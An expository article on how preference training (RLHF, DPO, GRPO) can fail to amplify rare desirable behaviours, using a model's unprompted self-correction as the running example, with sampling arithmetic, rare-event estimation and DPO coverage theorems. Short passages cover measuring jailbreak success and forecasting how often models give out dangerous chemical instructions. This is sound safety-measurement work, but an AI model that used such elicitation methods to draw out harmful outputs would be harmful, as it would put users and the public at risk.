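# The sampling bottleneck in preference training: whether rare desirable behaviours are ever generated or labelled

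## How preference data is made and where a behaviour can drop out

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about its responses. The model has already learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, which makes it fluent but does not teach it which of its many possible answers a user would want. Developers therefore sample several responses to the same prompt, have people or other models judge which are better, and train the model to make responses like those more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

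The sampling bottleneck is a suspected weakness of this arrangement. Judges can only compare responses that already exist. If a model almost never produces a certain kind of response, few examples of it reach the judges, and training may leave it about as rare as before, even if people would have liked it.

### From prompts to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, lays out the whole sequence. It begins with prompts, most of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. Hired labellers wrote the rest, and also wrote answers to about 13,000 of the training prompts. OpenAI then trained a model to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This produced the starting model, also known as the reference policy ("policy" is the field's word for a model seen as a rule for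 choosing what to write).

Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives thirty-six. The labels are noisy, as OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time.

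OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual assumption that the chance of a labeller preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split among labellers, and a gap of one point predicts that about 73 percent of them will choose the higher-scoring response.

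In the last step, the reward model replaces the labellers. The model in training writes responses to another 31,000 prompts, for which OpenAI collected no human labels. The reward model scores these responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm subtracts a KL penalty from each score for moving away from the reference policy. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model writing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

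Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. DPO doesn't sample responses during training, so the updates come only from the two responses in each pair. As *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) points out, the objective leaves out even the reference model's own top answer to the prompt. That answer's probability can still change because all responses share the same network weights, but no label guides that change.

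Current recipes mix these methods. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 pairs for DPO. For writing tasks, the developers sampled responses from a model and scored them with a reward model. For instruction-following, they built and labelled the pairs by hand. For safety, they compared using preferred refusals written by people with using ones the model wrote when given a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

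### Fixed or refreshed, own or borrowed

Two properties of preference data are often confused. One is whether the dataset stays fixed during training (offline) or gains new material as training goes on (online). The other is whether the responses come from the current version of the model being trained (on-policy) or from any other source (off-policy). *BPO* (2024) warns that online and on-policy are not equivalent, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Large Language Model Post-Training*.

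| | The model in training wrote the responses | Something else wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | The starting model's own samples, labelled once | Responses from other models or from people |
| Refreshed dataset | New samples at every step, labelled or scored at once | Samples from earlier versions of the model, still in the mix |

All four combinations are possible. Online AI feedback, a variant of DPO described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), belongs in the lower left because the current model writes two responses at each step and another language model picks the better one. *OffSeeker* (2026), on agents that carry out long research tasks, belongs in the upper left because its roughly 21,000 pairs were built from the starting model's own attempts. Data in that cell is on-policy only at first, since the first updates move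 the model away from the version that generated the data. The preference data for the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025) belongs in the upper right. Its preferred responses came from an outside model, Qwen3 32B, and its rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B.

Borrowed responses differ from what a model would write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports a check on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The starting models gave their own samples a higher probability than the dataset's responses in 84.3 to 96.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. This difference can help or hinder a model in learning a rare behaviour. Off-policy data can contain things the model would not reliably produce alone, as Zhao and colleagues stress. But a model trained on other models' responses gets no feedback on its own responses,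 a problem that *Just Say What You Want* (2024) criticises. The important factor in either case is coverage, or how much probability the source of the data gives to the responses one wants the model to learn.

DPO assumes that preference pairs are sampled from the reference policy, but Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset than collect new samples and labels.

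RLHF with a reward model is partly online and partly offline, because it scores newly generated responses using a reward model that was usually trained on older labels. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe the standard "online" procedure as fitting a reward model to a fixed offline dataset and then using it to score on-policy samples. Online and offline methods can therefore start from the same human judgements. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) build on this point in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, where they gave both kinds of method the same loss function and varied only where the responses came from. According to *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), some researchers class RLHF with an unchanging reward model as offline. For a rare behaviour, it is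 safer to ask whether any labelled pair ever contained it and whether the model in training ever samples it than to rely on these terms.

### A correction nobody asked for

Most people would probably welcome a model that says, unprompted, that its earlier answer was wrong. Suppose a user asks how many days lie between 3 March and 17 April, and the model answers 44 instead of 45. The user does not notice and asks for a payment schedule covering the period. A good reply would first say that the earlier figure was off by one, then give a schedule for 45 days. An ordinary reply would just give a schedule that contains the mistake.

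*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) calls this capacity autonomous self-correction and also requires the correction to hold for the rest of the conversation. In its example, a model suggests aspirin to a person with favism, an inherited condition in which some drugs destroy red blood cells. After being corrected, the model suggests another drug with the same danger. The proposal is conceptual and contains no estimate of how often models correct themselves.

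*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested a closely related behaviour, correcting a mistake within a single response. It placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished answer. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5 percent less often when the error was in their own text. The models had the knowledge to correct the error, since they could fix it when it appeared to be the user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap.

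That figure comes from planted errors, so it is little evidence of what happens in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as somebody else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, so they could have caught at least that share the first time. Models trained to reason at length showed little or no gap. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) is more encouraging, reporting some self-correction in every model tested when the planted error was in the reasoning. Language models can therefore correct themselves, but how likely they are to do so depends heavily on the model and the situation. Neither experiment measured that likelihood for a case like the payment schedule, where the mistake is a whole turn back.

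### Four places to lose it

**No prompt calls for it.** A model cannot correct an earlier answer in a conversation that has none. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that only 8.4 percent of the customer prompts in the InstructGPT comparison data were chat, and a chat prompt can lead to a correction only if it contains a mistake by the assistant. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that including long conversations makes labelling less efficient on a limited budget, and expect RLHF to work less well on them as a result. *Olmo 3* reports adding multi-turn prompts synthetically. Without a suitable prompt, sampling more responses or labelling them more carefully does not help.

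**No sample contains the behaviour.** Suppose the dataset does include the conversation with the wrong day count, and the developer samples four replies. If all four go straight to the schedule, labellers can rank them by layout or tone but have no correction to reward. The risk of this depends on the behaviour probability, which is the total chance that a sampled response to this prompt contains a correction in any wording. That probability is almost never exactly zero, because a language model gives some probability to nearly every string of words. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a threshold and count as "effective" only what a model produces with non-negligible probability. If the responses come from another model, that model's behaviour probability matters instead, and a model more prone to self-correction could supply the missing corrections.

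Tsui also counted words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "However" in public training datasets. The median response contained none in UltraFeedback and four other collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. This measure is crude because "However" often appears in prose that corrects nothing, while a correction like "I gave you the wrong figure earlier" contains no such word. We also can't tell from a finished dataset whether the corrections were lost at the prompt, during sampling or afterwards.

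**No labeller sees the behaviour beside an alternative.** A correction can appear in the samples but never enter a pair. In *OffSeeker*, a language model scored several attempts at each task, and the developers made four pairs by matching each of the two best with each of the two worst, leaving out everything ranked in between. Under that rule, if there were eight replies about the payment schedule, one that admits the mistake but formats the schedule clumsily could rank fifth and be left out. InstructGPT's labellers ranked every response they received, so no response that reached them could be lost this way. Even when a correction does enter a pair, the other reply has to lack one. If both replies admit the wrong day count, the model can learn from the label how to word a correction, but not whether to make one.

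**The labeller prefers the alternative.** A labeller who has not noticed the error sees one reply with a clean schedule and another that begins by admitting a mistake, and may well prefer the clean one. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people evaluating model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time, and they warn that confident wrong answers can earn approval. They also give an example of how pairwise labels can lose information about a behaviour's value. Option A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Option B is worth 10 when the evaluator recognises its merit, which happens 40 percent of the time, and seems worth 0 otherwise. B is worth 4 on average but loses 60 percent of comparisons.

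Tsui similarly suspects that human preferences in general strongly favour polished, error-free text, and that datasets labelled by AI inherit this preference. He inferred this from the word counts and did not have labellers compare corrections with polished replies. If he is right, sampling more corrections would do harm, because each additional one would enter the data as an example of what to avoid.

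### What a reward model can fill in

A reward model can score a behaviour that never appeared in its training pairs, because it assigns a number to any text. If it learned from the pairs that accuracy is good, it may rate a correction highly the first time one appears. But it may equally have learned that apologies tend to occur in rejected responses, and give a low score to a correction that contains one. The labels don't determine which of these happens, so the score is an extrapolation. Casper and colleagues note that many different reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data. They also note that reward models tend to be inaccurate on responses unlike those they were trained on, and that reinforcement learning tends to move the policy towards such responses.

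The usual fix is to collect new labels after some rounds of training, which works for behaviours the policy still produces. But if the reward model underrates a feature, Casper and colleagues expect the feature to fade from the policy's responses and therefore from the feedback, until no data is left to fix the reward model's error. A high score for corrections also helps only if the policy writes one at some point during training.

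When a trained model doesn't mention that its day count was wrong, the omission alone doesn't show the cause. The sampling hypothesis is that a behaviour can fail to become more common simply because the starting model rarely produces it, even though people would choose it over the usual reply. Testing this requires measuring how often models produce the behaviour, how often it reaches a labelled comparison, how often it wins there, and whether training then makes it more common. Corrections that rarely appear but win whenever they do would point to sampling, while if they appear and lose, the problem is in the labels.

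## The arithmetic of a rare behaviour

How much sampling limits the training of a behaviour depends on how rare the behaviour is and how many responses the developer collects. Suppose one model admits that it miscounted days in one reply out of a thousand, and another does so in one out of a million. A user would hardly notice the difference, but a developer who samples tens of thousands of replies from each would get some corrections to reward from the first model and probably none from the second.

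### Samples and pairs

Let p be the behaviour probability, and assume for now that it is the same for every prompt. A single sample lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so n independent samples all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one shows it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.001, this chance is 0.4 percent for four samples and 1.6 percent for sixteen. Reaching an even chance takes 693 samples, or about 693,000 if p is one in a million.

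Researchers who test models on programming and mathematics call this quantity pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses it for programs, where success means passing unit tests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also applies it to jailbreaks, where success means getting a model to break its rules.

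Pass@k also sets a ceiling on how often a behaviour can be returned by best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. At p = 0.001, best-of-16 would return a correction 1.6 percent of the time if the reward model always ranked corrections first, and less often if it sometimes scored a tidy schedule higher. Selection can therefore make a behaviour at most N times as common as it was.

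For preference pairs, the relevant count is the number in which exactly one response shows the behaviour. A pair is mixed in this way with probability 2p(1 − p), since either response can be the one that shows it. In 50,000 pairs with p = 0.001, a developer can expect about 100 mixed pairs. If p is one in a million, the expected number is 0.1, and the dataset has about a 90 percent chance of containing none.

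The labels are also noisy. If a labeller picks the response with the correction 70 percent of the time, about 70 of the 100 mixed pairs will be labelled in favour of correcting and 30 against, a net balance of 40 in a dataset of 50,000. At p = 0.0001 there are only ten mixed pairs, with about a 15 percent chance that labellers prefer the correction in no more than half of them.

Forty net labels may be enough. The other 49,900 pairs provide no evidence against corrections, and a simple statistical model with a separate weight for "contains a correction" could estimate that weight fairly well from 100 mixed pairs. This is harder for a neural network trained on each pair only a few times, because it must also learn that the correction, rather than some other difference between the two replies, explains the label.

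These counts assume that every prompt calls for a correction. If one in ten of InstructGPT's chat prompts, which made up 8.4 percent of the customer prompts, contained an earlier mistake by the assistant (an invented share), only 0.84 percent of prompts would call for the behaviour, and the 100 mixed pairs would shrink to less than one. The expected net number of labels in favour is

number of pairs × share of prompts that call for the behaviour × 2p(1 − p) × (2a − 1),

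where a is the chance that a label favours the behaviour. For 50,000 pairs and a = 0.7, it works out as follows.

| Behaviour probability | Mixed pairs if every prompt calls for it | Net labels in favour | Mixed pairs if 0.84 percent of prompts do | Net labels in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 396 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.084 | 0.034 |
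| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.00084 | 0.00034 |

Ranking several responses leaves these expected counts unchanged but bases them on fewer responses that contain a correction. If each pair has its own two responses, 50,000 pairs involve 100,000 responses, of which about 100 contain a correction at p = 0.001. Rankings of nine produce the same number of pairs from only 12,500 responses. Twelve or thirteen of those contain a correction, and each appears in eight mixed pairs, so one clumsy correction can spoil eight labels.

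### Groups with equal rewards

Reinforcement learning on fresh samples has a similar requirement. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm widely used for reasoning models, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response receives a reward. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives GRPO's formula for a response's advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

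Suppose a reply earns 1 if it corrects the day count and 0 if it doesn't. If all sixteen replies in a group ignore the mistake, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes no reward gradient. A KL penalty would only pull the model back towards the reference policy. At p = 0.001, 98.4 percent of groups contain no correction. Most of the other 1.6 percent contain just one. GRPO responds strongly to that correction, giving it an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, against −0.26 for each of the other replies.

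The *DAPO* system sampled sixteen responses to each of 512 prompts per step. If every prompt called for the behaviour and each response had a 0.001 probability of showing it, about eight groups per step would contain an example. At a probability of one in a million, one example would appear about every 122 steps on average.

Groups without signal are common even for fairly ordinary tasks. A group gives no signal when all its rewards agree, which happens with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ if each of its n responses succeeds with probability p. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four during a single training run of a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. About 55 percent of the groups were all wrong and 14.5 percent were all right, so 69 percent gave no signal.

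Differences between prompts make the problem worse. If every prompt had the average success rate of 32.5 percent, 56 percent of groups of two would have equal rewards, but Nie and colleagues measured 90 percent. On most prompts the model either always succeeded or never did. The same could happen with corrections. If one prompt in a hundred has p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0, the average is still 0.001, but only 0.8 percent of groups of sixteen contain a correction, about half as many as when every prompt has p = 0.001.

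*DAPO* discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step to the recipe raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. It does little for a rare behaviour, because with a fixed group size, prompts with a low success rate are nearly always discarded (*Reinforce-Ada*, 2025). The alternative is to keep sampling the same prompt until both a success and a failure appear. This takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses on average (*Single-stream Policy Optimization*, 2025), which is about 1,000 at p = 0.001 and a million at p = 0.000001.

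*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows mathematically that filtering also greatly increases the average penalty on wrong answers to hard prompts, while barely changing the average credit for right ones. Nearly all right answers to these prompts are in groups that the filter keeps, whereas most wrong answers are in groups it removes because they would have had no effect on training. As a result, the model learns mainly to avoid wrong answers it has already produced.

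Another option is to stop comparing responses with others in their own group. Nie and colleagues gave every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, so training on an all-wrong group lowers the probability of each of its answers and raises that of others. With groups of four, accuracy reached 73.8 percent, against 28.4 percent for the standard method; with groups of eight, the figures were 85.8 and 81.7 percent. They also prove that, with this scoring, all-wrong groups increase the chance of success on average. But for a behaviour that appears in one in a million responses, the increase is tiny, because nearly all the freed probability goes to other responses that lack the behaviour.

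Exactly equal rewards occur mostly with pass-or-fail checks. A reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, so sixteen payment schedules still produce a gradient even if none of them includes a correction. That gradient reflects differences in layout, tone or other features of the replies, and includes no direct comparison between correcting and not correcting.

### Growth over rounds

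Once a model trained on its own samples starts to learn a behaviour, each round of training makes the next one easier. Suppose each round triples the behaviour's odds, the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. A behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.1 percent reaches 2.6 percent after three rounds, 42 percent after six and 69 percent after seven. Over the first three rounds, the share of groups of sixteen samples that contain it rises from 1.6 to 35 percent.

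A behaviour that starts at one in a million would pass one half in the thirteenth round, only six rounds later than one that starts at one in a thousand. The extra rarity makes the most difference at the beginning, when the developer needs about a million samples to find one success instead of about a thousand. With a fixed dataset there is no such growth, because the number of mixed pairs stays at 100 however much the model changes.

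Many real algorithms use clipping to limit how quickly the odds can rise. Clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token (a word or part of one) by more than a set proportion per round of sampling. In *DAPO*'s example, a 20 percent limit lets a token at 0.01 rise only to 0.012 but doesn't effectively limit a token at 0.9. If a correction depended on one opening token with probability 0.001, that token would need 35 rounds to pass one half. *DAPO* raises the limit to 28 percent, which would reduce this to 26 rounds.

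One would expect such a run to stay flat for a while and then rise quickly. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report that a model that started at about 3.5 percent plateaued for 40 steps before succeeding, while a smaller one that started near 0.5 percent failed outright.

### What the KL penalty allows

The KL penalty might itself keep a rare behaviour rare, which can be checked mathematically. The training objective is the expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability.

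At the best possible policy, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot improve this total. The value of giving a response slightly more probability is its reward, minus beta × log(new probability / reference probability), minus beta. That value must therefore be the same for every response. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z,

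where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a belief update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that it holds for human preference rewards and automatic checks alike.

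If every response that shows the behaviour gets the same amount more reward than every response that doesn't, adding up the probabilities in each group shows that the best policy multiplies the behaviour's odds by exp(reward advantage / beta). With beta at 0.1 and an advantage of 1.4, the multiplier is exp(14), or about 1.2 million. A behaviour at one in a million would rise to about 55 percent. The net gain is small, because expected reward rises by 0.76 and the penalty by 0.69. An advantage of 1.4 is unremarkable, since under the usual model of preferences it means that 80 percent of labellers prefer the behaviour.

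A smaller advantage or a larger beta lowers the multiplier. If 70 percent of labellers prefer the behaviour, the advantage is 0.85 and the multiplier is about 4,800. That would still raise a behaviour from one in a thousand to 83 percent, but would raise one that starts at one in a million to only 0.5 percent. With an advantage of 1.4 and a beta of 0.5, the multiplier is only 16. The penalty can therefore be an obstacle in its own right for the rarest behaviours, though not in systems like *DAPO* that omit it.

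Where the objective does permit the change, what is missing is data. The formula describes the best policy for someone who knows the reward of every possible response, whereas training learns only from the responses it samples. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provides a useful comparison, as he calculates how GRPO with a KL penalty would behave if it could average over all possible responses. In each round, it would multiply the reference policy's odds of success by

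exp(1 / (beta × √(p(1 − p) + ε))),

where p is the success probability after the previous round and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that the success probability settles above its starting value, provided that value is greater than zero.

With beta at 1 and Mroueh's illustrative ε of 0.00001, a behaviour with a probability of 0.001, or even one in a million, would become almost certain after a single round. Actual training runs don't work like that, because a group of sixteen samples would usually give an estimated success rate of zero, leaving the update nothing to amplify.

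### Exact zeros and many wordings

No multiplier can raise a probability of zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but sampling settings can produce one. Top-p sampling, for example, limits the model to the most likely next tokens, up to a set share of the total probability. *DAPO* uses a share of 0.7 when evaluating its model. If a developer collected preference data with that setting, a correction that has to begin with an unlikely word would usually have no chance of appearing.

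In other cases the probability is only practically zero, meaning that the developer takes too few samples to be likely to see the behaviour. A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses will probably not appear in a dataset of 50,000 pairs, but it should appear about ten times in a training run that draws ten million responses to suitable prompts.

The probability of a behaviour is also the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that show it, so it can be much higher than the probability of any one response. An ordinary twenty-word reply has a probability of about one in a million if each word has a probability of one half. A model can admit the wrong day count in many ways, and 100,000 wordings with a probability of one in a hundred million each add up to one in a thousand. A low probability for one particular answer is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour is rare.

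In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when measuring how likely models were to give out dangerous chemical instructions. They could compute the probability of one specific sentence in a single pass through the model, but that probability didn't cover the same instructions in a different word order. For a more realistic measure, they sampled 100 to 500 outputs per prompt and counted those that contained a keyword indicating such instructions.

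### Measuring rare rates

All these calculations need a value for p, the true rate of the behaviour, which is hard to estimate when it is small. The probability of never seeing the behaviour in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. If 3,000 samples contain no examples, the rate is therefore probably below about 0.1 percent, but it could still be one in two thousand or one in a billion. Getting the bound down to one in a million takes about three million samples with no examples. Wu and Hilton (2024) make the same point with more extreme numbers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, where finding no examples cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

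Finding a few examples still leaves the rate uncertain. If 3 of 3,000 replies show the behaviour, the estimated rate is 0.1 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.29 percent. Labelling errors add to the uncertainty, since an automatic judge that wrongly flags one reply in 500 will give a rate of 0.2 percent for a behaviour that never occurs.

Pass@k needs care for similar reasons. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that putting the measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ consistently underestimates it. The paper instead calculates the probability that k responses drawn without replacement from the collected samples include at least one success. With one success in 100 samples, this gives a pass@10 of 10 percent, compared with 9.6 percent from the simpler formula. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate is possible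 from fewer than k samples, so estimating pass@1,000 from 100 responses requires further assumptions.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed by drawing them from a different distribution, in which the behaviour is common, and reweighting them to correct for the change. Suppose half the model's replies contain a correction when a system prompt asks it to check its earlier answers. Each of those replies is weighted by its probability without the system prompt divided by its probability with it. If every weight is 0.002, the estimated rate without the system prompt is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001. If spontaneous corrections are worded differently from requested ones, they may seldom appear in the samples, and the estimate would then usually be too low.

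Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on three small language models. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token next, for tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They knew the true rates from about 4.3 billion samples but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling. A single token is much simpler than a correction in the middle of a conversation, so it is unclear how well these results would carry over to such corrections.

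*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero. The paper proposes dividing a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could become six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each stage, the method keeps the cases that passed, makes varied copies of them and continues. This method often gave the most accurate estimates when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, a method that tended to overestimate could do better.

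Jones and colleagues instead forecast from the most extreme cases. They estimate the probability of the behaviour for each prompt in a small test set, transform the ten highest values, and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of how rare such high values are. They then extend the line to a much larger set of prompts. They used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, and for dangerous requests 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the new prompts resemble the old ones, and a forecast based on ten values can shift considerably with the choice of test set.

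Jones and colleagues had harmful behaviours in mind, but the method should apply equally to desirable ones. A developer could use it to predict whether a larger collection of prompts would include some on which the model often corrects itself. Those prompts would produce mixed pairs with the fewest samples.

### Rare behaviours that nobody wants

The same shortage of examples makes rare undesirable behaviours hard to correct. If a model does something harmful once in a million responses, a dataset of 50,000 pairs will probably contain no label against it. Yet the model would do it about a thousand times in a billion responses, and Jones and colleagues note that deployed models handle billions of queries a day. Wu and Hilton conclude that if even one occurrence would be unacceptable, developers can't rely on ordinary training to make the behaviour rare enough.

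Fresh sampling also helps less here, because the behaviour becomes rarer with each round instead of more common. If a harmful behaviour starts at 1 percent of responses, and training cuts its odds to a third each round, a system that draws 8,192 responses per round will have about 82 examples to penalise in the first round. After four rounds, the behaviour appears in about one in 8,000 responses, so a typical round contains one example. Penalties then become steadily less frequent, while the behaviour is still common enough to appear many times a day in a widely used product.

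Developers therefore often search for inputs that trigger the behaviour and add them to the training data, which is called adversarial training. Wu and Hilton point out that training against inputs found by one search method generally gives little protection against inputs found by another.

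## Theorems about training on a fixed set of pairs

Training on a fixed dataset can make a behaviour more or less common even if the dataset contains no example of it. A model's probabilities add up to one, so any probability that the labelled responses lose goes to other responses, including some that no labeller saw. Theorems about DPO give conditions under which this shift has good results, and others under which the data does not control the shift at all.

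### The reward implied by a policy

DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to give the reward:

reward = beta × log(new probability / reference probability) + beta × log Z.

Every policy therefore implies a reward function for which it would be the best policy. Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards, as the derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows. The loss for a preference pair is

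−log σ(implied reward of the preferred response − implied reward of the rejected response),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) converts a gap between two rewards into the predicted chance that a labeller picks the first response.

Suppose the reference policy gives a probability of 0.001 to one reply, a correction that admits the wrong day count, and 0.2 to another, a plain payment schedule. Before training, the gap between their implied rewards is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the correction's probability to 0.01 and lowers the schedule's to 0.1, then with beta at 0.1 the implied rewards are 0.23 for the correction and −0.07 for the schedule, leaving out the shared Z term. The predicted preference for the correction rises to 57 percent, and the loss falls to 0.55.

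Dividing both new probabilities by ten would leave the loss at 0.55, because the loss depends only on the gap. The correction's probability would fall back to 0.001, and almost 10 percent of the probability would have moved to responses outside the pair. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that there is no theoretical guarantee that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward.

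### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues ask how much of the space of possible responses the data must cover before such a guarantee exists. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a number C such that no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. A policy could always give the response that the reference policy is least likely to give, so C must be at least one divided by that response's reference probability. A response with a reference probability of one in a million requires a C of at least a million, and longer or stranger responses require far more. If the reference policy gives some response a probability of zero, no finite C is large enough and global coverage fails.

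Local coverage applies the same limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Its coefficient is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy generated the responses and that the learned reward's average squared error, over responses drawn from that policy, is at most a small number e. A policy's score is its expected reward minus the KL penalty, and its regret is how far that score falls below the best possible score. Under global coverage, the regret of DPO is at most a constant times C × √e. Without global coverage, a policy can meet the error bound and still score minus infinity. They prove a similar failure for IPO, a close relative of DPO. For reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model, regret is at most a constant times the local coefficient times √e, so global coverage isn't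 needed.

The coefficient enters because the reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses, whereas regret depends on the responses of the trained policy and the best policy. If a policy can give a response C times as often as the reference policy, an error on that response can count C times as much. Offsetting poor coverage takes many more labels. In the error bound that Song and colleagues use, e is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so √e falls only with the square root of that number. Offsetting a coefficient a thousand times larger would therefore take a million times as many pairs.

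### A response nobody labelled

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail, using a case with three possible responses, of which the reference policy produces only two. Suppose, for example, that the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, every response has a true reward of zero, and beta is 0.1. No response is better than another, so the best policy is the reference policy itself, and Z is 1.

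Now suppose DPO returns a policy whose implied reward for each of the two seen responses is −0.01 instead of 0. The average squared error is only 0.0001. The new probability of each seen response is 0.5 × exp(−0.01 / 0.1), or about 0.452, so together they have 90.5 percent. The other 9.5 percent must go to the third response, which the reference policy never produces and nobody labelled. The KL divergence then contains log(0.095 / 0), so the penalty is infinite and the policy scores minus infinity.

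The DPO loss would not reveal the problem, because both implied rewards are too low by the same amount and the gap between them is still zero, which is correct. A policy that gave the two seen responses 5 percent each and the third 90 percent would have the same loss. Song and colleagues exclude that policy by requiring each implied reward to be accurate on its own, which preference pairs cannot ensure.

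The third response would have a probability of 9.5 percent whether it was an honest correction or dangerous instructions, because no label applies to it. So if a behaviour is absent from the pairs, they don't determine how common it becomes, and DPO won't necessarily keep it rare.

A score of minus infinity exaggerates the damage, though, because it comes entirely from dividing by zero. If the reference policy gave the third response a probability of one in a million, the same trained policy would have a KL divergence of about 1.0 and a penalty of about 0.1. Its regret would also be 0.1, while C × √e would be at least 10,000. Users would notice what the model writes in that 9.5 percent of cases, which could be anything from excellent to harmful.

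### What a bounded reward model changes

Reinforcement learning avoids infinite penalties because it measures the KL divergence on responses that the model generates during training. A finite reward cannot offset an infinite penalty, so the best policy gives no probability to a response that the reference policy cannot produce. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R / beta. DPO's implied reward has no such limit, because its loss does not constrain the probability ratio for a response outside the data. Song and colleagues add that an unbounded reward model would make reinforcement learning fail in the same way, but that developers normally clip or rescale rewards.

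The limit is loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and beta at 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 20. A policy within that limit could always give a response that has a probability of two in a billion under the reference policy, so the local coefficient could be close to 500 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still amplify errors exponentially, so they must separately assume that the local coefficient is reasonably small.

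The guarantee also depends on a reward model fitted to the offline pairs. Suppose this model overrates one response by one point and scores all others correctly. If the reference policy gives that response a probability of one in 10,000, the average squared error is again 0.0001. If all true rewards are equal and beta is 0.1, the best policy under the learned reward would give this response 69 percent of the probability. The response is now well within what the reference policy can produce, but the bound on the reward model does not prevent the mistake.

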